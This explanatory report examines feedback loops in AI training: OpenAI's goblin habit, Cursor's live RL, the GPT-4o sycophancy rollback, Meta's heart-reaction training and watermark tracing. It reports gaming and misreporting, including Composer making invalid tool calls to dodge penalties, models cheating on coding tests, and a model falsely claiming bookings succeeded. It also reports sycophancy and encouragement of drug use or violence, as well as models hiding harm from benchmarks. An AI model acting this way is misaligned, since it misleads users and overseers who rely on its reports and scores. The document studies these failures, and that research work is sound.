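The longest record is a set of ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to January 2026, containing about 138,000 conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their histories under European data-protection law and donate them. These users asked about increasingly diverse topics over time, the opposite of what the lock-in hypothesis predicts. But all of them had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the study provides little evidence about people who tried ChatGPT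 and gave up.

Their conversations also suggest that diversity is an unreliable measure of a model's influence. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent, most noticeably after the release of GPT-4o. A suggestion can lead users to subjects they would not otherwise have raised, so their messages cover more topics. A monitor that checks only for falling diversity would miss this influence.

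Personalization could hide a loop in another way. In the simulation with artificial authors, updates that relied more on each author's own feedback raised final diversity from 0.057 to 0.171. Qiu and colleagues argue that a personalized model could still lock in each user's beliefs separately. If that happened, users might remain as different from one another as before while each became harder to persuade. With one person and one AI, however, their threshold for lock-in becomes λ₁λ₂ = 1, which requires much more mutual trust than in the example with 100 people.

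### Randomizing the update

None of the 2026 studies repeats the kink test, and repeating it on WildChat would have most of the same problems. Qiu and colleagues call for randomized trials instead, and note that AI companies are well placed to run them because they have more users and longer histories. Outsiders could try the browser-extension experiments described earlier.

A company could, for example, keep a random share of its users on the old version for several months after an update. If people on the new version began to write less varied messages than people on the old one, the new version would be the cause. The company would pay to run both versions, and some users would wait longer for improvements.

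Such a trial would still test only the first link. To test the second, the company would have to train two otherwise identical successor models, one with the recent conversations and one without, and compare their outputs. It could start with smaller models to limit the cost.

The kink test is much easier to run because it needs only existing logs, but its results come late. Analysts need weeks or months of conversations after an update to estimate the new slope, and by then people are already using that version. Analysts could still finish before the company trains the next version if the retraining cycle is long enough. A randomized comparison takes time too, but the company can start it on the day of the update and decide from the results whether to train on the new conversations.

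## Tracing a verbal habit through training: ChatGPT's goblins

While the WildChat researchers suspected a feedback loop and looked for its effects, OpenAI noticed an odd effect, that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more and more often, and worked backwards to a cause. The loop it describes runs through replies that models generate during training, so it doesn't require users to change their behaviour.

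The first clear sign of the habit came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words were still rare, so nobody was especially alarmed.

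A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4, which was in use by March 2026. In a post on the forum Hacker News titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 reported three mentions of goblins in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI's staff had also noticed the increase, and the company started a second analysis.

### Splitting the replies by personality

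ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) that called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy replies therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other replies.

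Mentions of goblins should have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up a fashionable word from the internet. But this uneven distribution didn't explain why Nerdy replies contained so many. The Nerdy prompt encouraged whimsy, and people who enjoy fantasy games may have been more likely to choose that personality. A third of the mentions came from replies that didn't use the Nerdy setting.

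### Comparing replies under each reward

A model produces many replies to the same task during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score replies with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

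Comparing replies to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins mostly appear in tasks that earn high scores anyway, such as writing fantasy stories. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. A reward unrelated to the words would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2 percent requires at least 21, and an unrelated reward would favour the words in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3 percent of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because it treats the datasets as independent and ignores that the analysts picked out the most suspicious reward.

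Replies that mention goblins are probably more playful overall, so they may have been rewarded for their playfulness rather than for the word. Engineers could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the reply again. Either way, training on that reward would make goblins more common.

### Following the habit beyond its setting

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI therefore counted goblin mentions throughout training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 40 per 1,000 replies with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.1 to almost 0.4 without it.

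This shows that the model was not only obeying the Nerdy instructions. Most likely, a habit learned under one prompt transferred to the others, although something else in training could have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI does not report having done this.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of transfer on small open models. They generated thousands of replies that mentioned goblins, then fine-tuned models on them under various system prompts, including the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they trained only under persona prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8 percent of replies under the training prompt but 0.4 percent under other prompts.

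The result changed when the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt. After the same persona training, goblins appeared in 72.8 percent of replies under the training prompt and 68.0 percent under the other prompts. The first stage alone had produced 46.4 percent, so the persona training added about 22 points under the other prompts, where previously it had added almost nothing.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this overlap in another test by teaching two different habits. After the goblin training, they used persona prompts to train models to praise users' answers to arithmetic problems, then measured how often the models confirmed wrong answers. The rate was 7.4 points higher under the training prompt than under other prompts. Without the earlier goblin training, the gap was 20.7 points.

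These experiments suggest that a habit learned under a Nerdy prompt does not necessarily spread by itself, but is much more likely to spread if the model also trains on examples of the habit without that prompt. This would happen if a developer put Nerdy replies into its general fine-tuning data. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues ran one reinforcement-learning experiment, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tests under a programmer prompt. It then cheated in 42 to 55 percent of cases under three other prompts, including one that prohibited cheating.

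### The loop inside the laboratory

OpenAI's last step was to search the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation turned up other overused creatures: raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word.
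3. The word becomes more common in rollouts, the replies that the model generates during training.
4. Developers use rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

The first three steps need only a faulty reward and can all happen within a single training run. Outputs return as training data only at the fourth step, and there is less evidence for this step. The search found the words in GPT-5.5's training data, but OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were, which models wrote them or how much they affected GPT-5.5.

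GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. The increase looks like an effect of reused outputs, but transfer alone could explain it if GPT-5.5's training included the faulty reward, which OpenAI didn't yet know about when that training began.

Some invented numbers show how the two causes could combine. Suppose the reward adds one goblin per 1,000 replies in each generation, and each model inherits a third of its predecessor's habit, the same share as in Hardt's example of web text. The rate is 1 per 1,000 in the first model, 1.33 in the second and 1.44 in the third, and it levels off at 1.5. If engineers removed only the reward, the habit would die out over successive models, whereas removing only the reused replies would lower the rate to 1. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered the creature words out of its training data,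 so even if goblins disappeared completely, it would be impossible to tell from that how much each cause had contributed.

A direct test would be to train two models, as suggested for WildChat, one on data containing the creature examples and the other on data with substitutes in their place. This is easier than the experiments on video platforms because a laboratory controls every step and needs no users. Storing the model version and prompt behind each reused reply would also help, because a word search can find the examples but can't show where they came from.

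### Counts from outside OpenAI

Other people's observations are better evidence of the habit than of its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. Arena had plotted successive GPT models' use of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words in its own traffic, and said that this confirmed the phenomenon. Its data are useful because Arena did not instruct GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning creatures. OpenAI had given Codex such an instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and allows relevant uses. Someone counting mentions of goblins in Codex would therefore have underestimated the habit.

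*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports about an hour of direct tests, which gave misleading results. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, while GPT-5.5 never did. The post took this as evidence against training on human feedback as the cause, and leaned towards coding personas instead. An update then linked to OpenAI's account.

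The tests asked for creatures and favourite words, but the habit was to use goblins as metaphors in conversations about other things. The tests were also very small. If a habit shows up in 1 percent of replies, ten replies have only about a 10 percent chance of containing an example.

The words may have become common before OpenAI first measured them. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) searches one person's chat history and finds "gremlin" in November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" in March 2025. It suggests that the words came from the social network Tumblr, whose users call themselves goblins and gremlins, and that a casual tone makes ChatGPT more likely to use them. One person's history can't show how common the words were, but it fits OpenAI's remark that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. If it did, the reward amplified an existing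 habit.

### A warning too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, and OpenAI added the instruction quoted above, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the model.

About four months passed between the first count and the discovery of the cause. To be useful, a warning had to come before GPT-5.5's training started, well before its release. Developers who work on the next model while people are still getting used to the current one have less time to catch a problem than their release dates suggest.

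An automatic word count could have detected the change without a researcher happening to notice goblins. Engineers would give the old and new models the same prompts and list the words that had become more common. Checking 50,000 words at once requires a strict threshold, a p-value of about one in a million. If "goblin" appeared in 1 in 10,000 replies before GPT-5.1 and 2.75 in 10,000 afterwards, the engineers would need roughly 400,000 replies from each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at that threshold. That is feasible for a large laboratory, though the list would also contain many harmless changes.

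But OpenAI already had a count in November. It didn't have an explanation, and splitting the mentions by personality would have been an easy way to start looking for one. The concentration in Nerdy replies may have been weaker with GPT-5.1, so an earlier split might have revealed less.

An even earlier check would have been to examine the reward before using it. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that turns a reward model into readable criteria. One language model writes a set of criteria, a second uses them to choose between pairs of replies, and the first learns to write criteria that lead the second to the same choices as the reward model. For a reward model based on the preferences of ordinary users, the criteria showed that it favored confident replies that accept the user's premise.

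This method might well have missed the goblins. In that example the criteria agreed with the reward model on about 76 percent of new pairs, so they could miss a preference that affects few replies. The criteria might also have described the Nerdy reward as favouring playful language, which was its purpose. OpenAI later used Codex to compare replies with and without a particular word. That comparison is more likely than this method to expose such a fault, provided engineers run it on every unusual word.

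*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having reasoning models search real conversations for faults that show up in users' responses. This method could have picked up the complaints about overfamiliarity, but only after release. It might have missed the goblins, since most users probably don't comment on an occasional mention of one.

Developers can also try to contain a habit they haven't identified. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour when it has no system prompt. In one test, they taught a model to mention goblins when told it was a helpful assistant. The penalty cut the share of replies mentioning goblins under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, but the habit remained under the training prompt. Because the penalty preserves whatever the model did before, it would not remove a goblin habit learned in earlier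 training.

OpenAI mentions in one sentence that the investigation produced new tools for auditing models' behaviour, but it does not appear to have described them since. It broadly released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but does not appear to have published goblin counts for that model. Those counts would help show whether the repairs worked.

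### Why an attitude is harder to trace

*The goblins are the paperclips*, another LessWrong post, argues that people noticed this fault only because it appeared as a single noun that anyone can search for. Habits in how a model formats its answers, how confident it sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question could spread between settings in the same way. According to the post, such cases are probably much more common than the ones people notice. This is plausible, but the post offers no count.

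A word is easy to trace at every stage of an investigation because a computer can run the same search on users' conversations, training rollouts and old fine-tuning data. Detecting an attitude such as excessive agreement, which rewards based on users' reactions can encourage, requires a classifier, and the classifier will make mistakes. If 1 percent of fine-tuning examples are too agreeable, a classifier that catches 80 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the rest will flag 10.7 percent of the data. Only about one in 13 flagged examples will actually be too agreeable. Deleting them all would remove many replies that agreed with the user because the user was right.

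Investigators can still trace an attitude if they know there is something to find. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team secretly trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when the scores were flawed. Three of the four teams that then investigated the model worked out what it had learned. Their methods included questioning the model, examining its internal activity and analyzing its training data. All three had access to that data, which outside auditors of a commercial assistant normally lack.

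## Training an assistant on its users' reactions: Cursor and ChatGPT

The goblins spread through replies that OpenAI's models generated during training. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI assistants, deliberately runs a loop through its users. It trains an assistant on their reactions, releases the new version within hours and collects reactions to that one. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' ratings to the model's training, and withdrew it days later. Both companies knew they had a feedback loop, but it was harder to notice when the model had learned to earn good reactions in ways nobody wanted.

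### Rewards for accepted suggestions

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

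0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model scores best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent.

The training calculation is valid only for actions taken by the current version, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can work out the next adjustment. For Tab, this took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers benefited from fewer interruptions, but the higher rate alone doesn't show that the model had become better at predicting edits, because it could have withheld suggestions that were less likely to be accepted.

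### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. In March 2026 Cursor published *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which describes how it trains Composer by reinforcement learning (RL) on live use. Cursor serves one version, collects billions of tokens (pieces of words) from users' interactions with it, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs evaluations, including CursorBench, which the research group Epoch AI describes as tasks taken from real Cursor sessions and scored for correctness. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle can take as little as five hours.

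In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. The account doesn't include a sample size, duration or margin of error, or specify whether the first two measures were part of the reward.

At this pace, a two-week test could span 67 versions. Keeping one group of users on an old version would show the effect of the training process overall, but the test couldn't judge each version before the next one replaced it. Slow consequences are also a problem. Users usually react within an hour of an edit, but if a bug comes to light a week later, Cursor may have released more than 30 versions by then. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer in future, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished task.

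### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those tasks from producing a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 30 percent chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call isn't counted. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and the responses that replace them can include broken calls, because those aren't penalized. Stripe's fraud filter left a similar gap in its data, because the payments it blocked had no outcome. Cursor fixed its problem by counting broken calls as failures.

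The second fault was subtler because it involved a useful behavior, asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. A question is sensible when the request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored a risky edit over another question. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues caught the problem "through monitoring" and changed the reward to stabilize the rate. They probably noticed it in Composer's editing percentage, which they chart over time.

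### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended work. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect alerts developers to a bug.

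Their own examples give this argument only limited support. They say monitoring, not user complaints, revealed the excess questions, and they don't explain how they found the broken calls. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both cases it didn't, and a model that exploits such a fault gets a higher reward even when the users are real.

Real users produce evidence that a simulation lacks, such as annoyed messages and deleted code, but a company can misread it. Suppose users make 100 requests, 60 simple and 40 risky, and keep 90 percent of simple edits and 50 percent of risky ones. If Composer attempts everything, users keep 74 of its 100 edits. If it asks a question instead of making each risky edit, they keep 54 of 60. The share of edits kept rises from 74 to 90 percent, but users end up with 20 fewer lasting edits. Counting edits per request would reveal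 the problem, because the number falls from 1 to 0.6.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

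A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

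Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the model.

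After monitoring the release for two days, OpenAI could see the problem clearly. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions were among the signals OpenAI was watching, which partly supports Cursor's claim. But OpenAI got the warning only after it had released the model to everyone. The warning did come in time for the next update, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024.

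OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned an optional "alpha" stage for volunteers in some cases, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. The testers were right to be uneasy this time, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how much weight their impressions deserve. A sycophancy evaluation is easier than hands-on testing to repeat from one version to the next.

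### When the metric is also the reward

The A/B test failed partly because it relied on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had added to the reward. An invented example shows why this can't work. Suppose users approve of 80 percent of replies that agree with them and 50 percent of replies that don't, whether or not the reply is correct. Users are wrong 30 percent of the time. A model that always answers correctly agrees with them 70 percent of the time and gets an approval rate of

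0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

A model that always agrees scores 0.80 on approval but is correct only 70 percent of the time. Training on approval favours this model, and an A/B test that measures approval would confirm that choice. A larger test would only make the company more certain of it. The test detects that users respond to the model, but it cannot show whether a rise in approval comes from better answers or from flattery.

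Meta ran a live experiment of this kind, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained versions of a Llama model to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and checked it against A/B tests of ten earlier chatbot versions, where its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in users' reactions. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the check couldn't show whether the scores would stay reliable once a model was trained to raise them.

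They then compared three new versions, with at least a million prompts each. All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent with a weight of 0.3.

The researchers also read the replies and found that the model's tone had become more positive and bubbly. Overtraining on hearts could make it repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart at the end of a warm conversation, so the model had probably learned to imitate those endings. Separate helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell in both versions. Han and colleagues preferred the smaller weight. An increase of 28 percent means roughly 1.3 hearts per 1,000 messages instead of 1, so a reaction to very few messages had changed the chatbot's overall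 tone.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could penalize flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. However, Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

### Better answers and harder requests

Even a metric that isn't part of the reward can mislead if users change what they ask for. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) imagines two models with 100 users each, all of whom first ask for a routine email. Each model gives 90 of its users a usable draft. The draft is excellent for 10 of the old model's users and 80 of the new model's. Users who get an excellent draft next ask for something difficult, those who get a merely usable one ask for another routine email, and the rest leave.

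| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests: routine, difficult | 80, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Success on second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of task but looks worse in the A/B test. A fixed set of test questions would rank the two correctly. A model can also improve its average by steering people towards easy requests. Cursor's 3.13 percent fall in dissatisfied messages could therefore mean that Composer got better or that users gave it easier work. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the results for each type of task alongside the average.

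Longer conversations can make the comparison more or less precise. In a simplified linear model, Li multiplies the user's sensitivity to the assistant's replies by the assistant's sensitivity to the user's prompts. If the product is below 1, observing more turns reduces the variance of the estimate. If it is above 1, early chance differences grow from turn to turn, and the variance increases exponentially.

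### Earlier tests for hidden incentives

Well before assistants learned from live users, researchers were concerned that a model could raise its score by changing its own data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built "unit tests" for this, which are very simple problems that make such behaviour easy to recognize.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected error in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random in the next round and is easy to predict. If that other number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by 1 in the next round. A learner that considers only its current error should never make that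 prediction.

Ordinary training passed the test, but population-based training often failed it when the population was large. This method runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that has made its own data easier scores well, so the method copies it.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed context swapping, which keeps moving the learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's influence on its environment benefits a different learner. It worked in the unit tests but not in a simulated news recommender. In the recommender, population-based training improved accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further.

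Companies select models in a similar way. A developer that tests several versions on users for weeks and keeps the highest-rated one may choose a version that changed users' habits, even if each version was trained only on immediate reactions. Rotating users among the versions would weaken this effect but would also make lasting changes in users harder to measure.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

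Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the danger of learning from ratings directly. In each round, they had a small, safety-trained Llama model talk with simulated users, then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed, because the simulated customer couldn't see the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted approval.

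In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2 percent of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Average ratings would also be a poor way to detect the problem, since a rise of 50 percentage points among 2 percent of users raises the overall figure by only one point.

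Two attempted repairs made the problem harder to see. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting flagged replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, which only the developer can do. They designed the users' weaknesses, so the experiments show what behavior training on ratings can produce, but not how often real users would reward it.

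### When learning from users lasts

Most experiments on learning from feedback cover only a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* followed small models through 127 simulated runs, some lasting a year. Each model worked during the day and trained at night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In a simulated shop, models whose judge had access to the true outcome rose from 13 points out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work averaged 55 after a week but only 27 after two.

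Models that learned from users' reactions depended on a judge that could tell approval from politeness. One judge treated warm thanks as praise even when the attempt had failed, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A stricter judge kept four of five runs between 53 and 60 points for two weeks, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. They had learned from only about two examples a day, of which no more than a tenth were failures. The paper does not establish whether having so few examples caused the decline.

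Even reading users' reactions perfectly would not be enough if users can't check the result. In a customer-service simulation, customers sincerely thanked the assistant for changes it had not made correctly, and 80 percent of the conversations it learned from were failures. Cursor's product is a relatively favourable case because programmers can run the code Composer writes. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a medical or legal problem often has no comparable way to test the answer.

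Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures, so the first night gives a fairer comparison. Of the 20 runs that learned from a separate judge of users' reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with 3 points or fewer. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

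Making better use of each reaction might help with the scarcity. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into corrections that any good answer would need, optional preferences, and remarks with no information about the task. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour, while a request for a kitchen analogy changes its behaviour only where such an analogy seems suitable. They report strong results on two feedback benchmarks. However, the method learns from existing logs, and a single round of training can't show what happens once the improved model's conversations become the next logs.

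Early improvement also doesn't guarantee that further training will help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. When these "hacked" answers started at a share of 0.1, correctness improved throughout the run. At 0.5 it declined from the start, and at 0.3 it rose and then fell. A test during that rise would have shown a real improvement and given the developer no reason to stop.

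## Marking a model's text to see whether it returns as training data

Most of an assistant's text has nothing as searchable as ChatGPT's goblins, so its origin is hard to trace once people have copied it to the web. A developer can watermark the text beforehand by building a secret random pattern into the choice of words. If a later model's word choices tend to follow the same pattern, some of the marked text has probably reached its training data.

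Watermarking a model's text uses the same idea as Google's detector. The developer adds a known random disturbance to the text and looks for it one generation later. Unlike that detector, a watermark can reveal feedback that occurs through retraining.

### Green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to mark a model's text. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes the tokens in it somewhat more likely. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so no word is favoured everywhere and readers don't notice the mark. In the paper's example, a marked passage contains 28 green tokens, when 9 would be expected if a person had written it.

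To test a text, an investigator with the key counts the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time, so that text with no connection to the key should be 50 percent green. If 51,000 of 100,000 independent tokens are green, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (51,000 − 50,000) / √(100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1,000/158 ≈ 6.3.

Chance would produce such an excess about once in 8 billion tests. With 510 green tokens out of 1,000, z is only 0.63, which chance could easily produce. But z grows with the sample size, so a million tokens at the same 51 percent give a z of 20, although the preference is no stronger. A large sample can therefore clearly reveal a preference too weak to notice in any single reply.

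### Training a second model on marked text

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested whether the pattern survives training. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, both with and without a watermark. At each step of generation, the previous two tokens determined which quarter of the vocabulary was green. They then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures in which between 0 and 100 percent of the text was watermarked.

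Counting green tokens in the second model's ordinary writing worked poorly. The green lists for different pairs of tokens are unrelated, so the model could learn to prefer green tokens only after pairs that appeared in the marked text it was trained on. When the researchers had the model's weights, they fed it marked text and recorded its most likely next token at each point. When they could see only its replies, they prompted it with instructions written by the first model and counted only tokens that followed pairs common in marked text.

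The results also depended on whether the marked text used in training was available for the test, or only other marked text from the same source. The last column of the table gives the p-value, the probability of an excess at least this large if the model had never trained on marked text.

| Access to the second model | Marked text available | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
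| Weights | Used in training | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Replies only | Used in training | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | Other text | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Weights | Other text | 10% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Replies only | Other text | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

A developer testing its own next model has the weights and may have logs of everything the previous model wrote. But only a tiny part of that text may have reached the training data, and the rest dilutes the test. Sander and colleagues measured this effect with marked text making up 5 percent of the training data. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁶ when a twentieth of the test text had been in the training data, and about 10⁻⁶, still strong evidence, when only a thousandth had.

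All these results come from fine-tuning. The same 14 million tokens would be a tiny share of a large model's pretraining data, so the percentages in the table do not show what the test could detect after pretraining.

### False alarms from repeated text

The calculation of z assumes that the tokens are independent. If the 100,000 tokens consisted of 1,000 phrases repeated 100 times each, they would carry only as much information as 1,000 tokens, and the z of 6.3 should be 0.63. Sander and colleagues therefore counted each combination of tokens only once.

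That wasn't enough, because a model can also copy marked phrases from its prompt. When they tested the replies of a model that had never trained on marked text, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, a false positive. After they excluded pairs that had already appeared in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives the same warning about copying.

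### Fainter marks, paraphrase and filtering

Tests that rely on replies alone did worse in later experiments. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 models for each version of a watermark on a teacher model's solutions to maths problems. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 percent, Sander and colleagues' test detected 29 percent of the models when the watermark depended on one preceding token, but 1.3 percent when it depended on three. The test also did badly when the teacher wrote at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model keep to its most likely words.

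The type of watermark probably explains part of the difference. Sander and colleagues used one that raised the odds of green tokens about twentyfold, while Chang and colleagues mostly used one that leaves the average probability of each word unchanged, as commercial watermarks do. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had found that models need many more examples to learn such faint marks. These marks can still pass from model to model, and *TextSeal* (2026) reports reliable detection of three watermarks in models whose weights were available.

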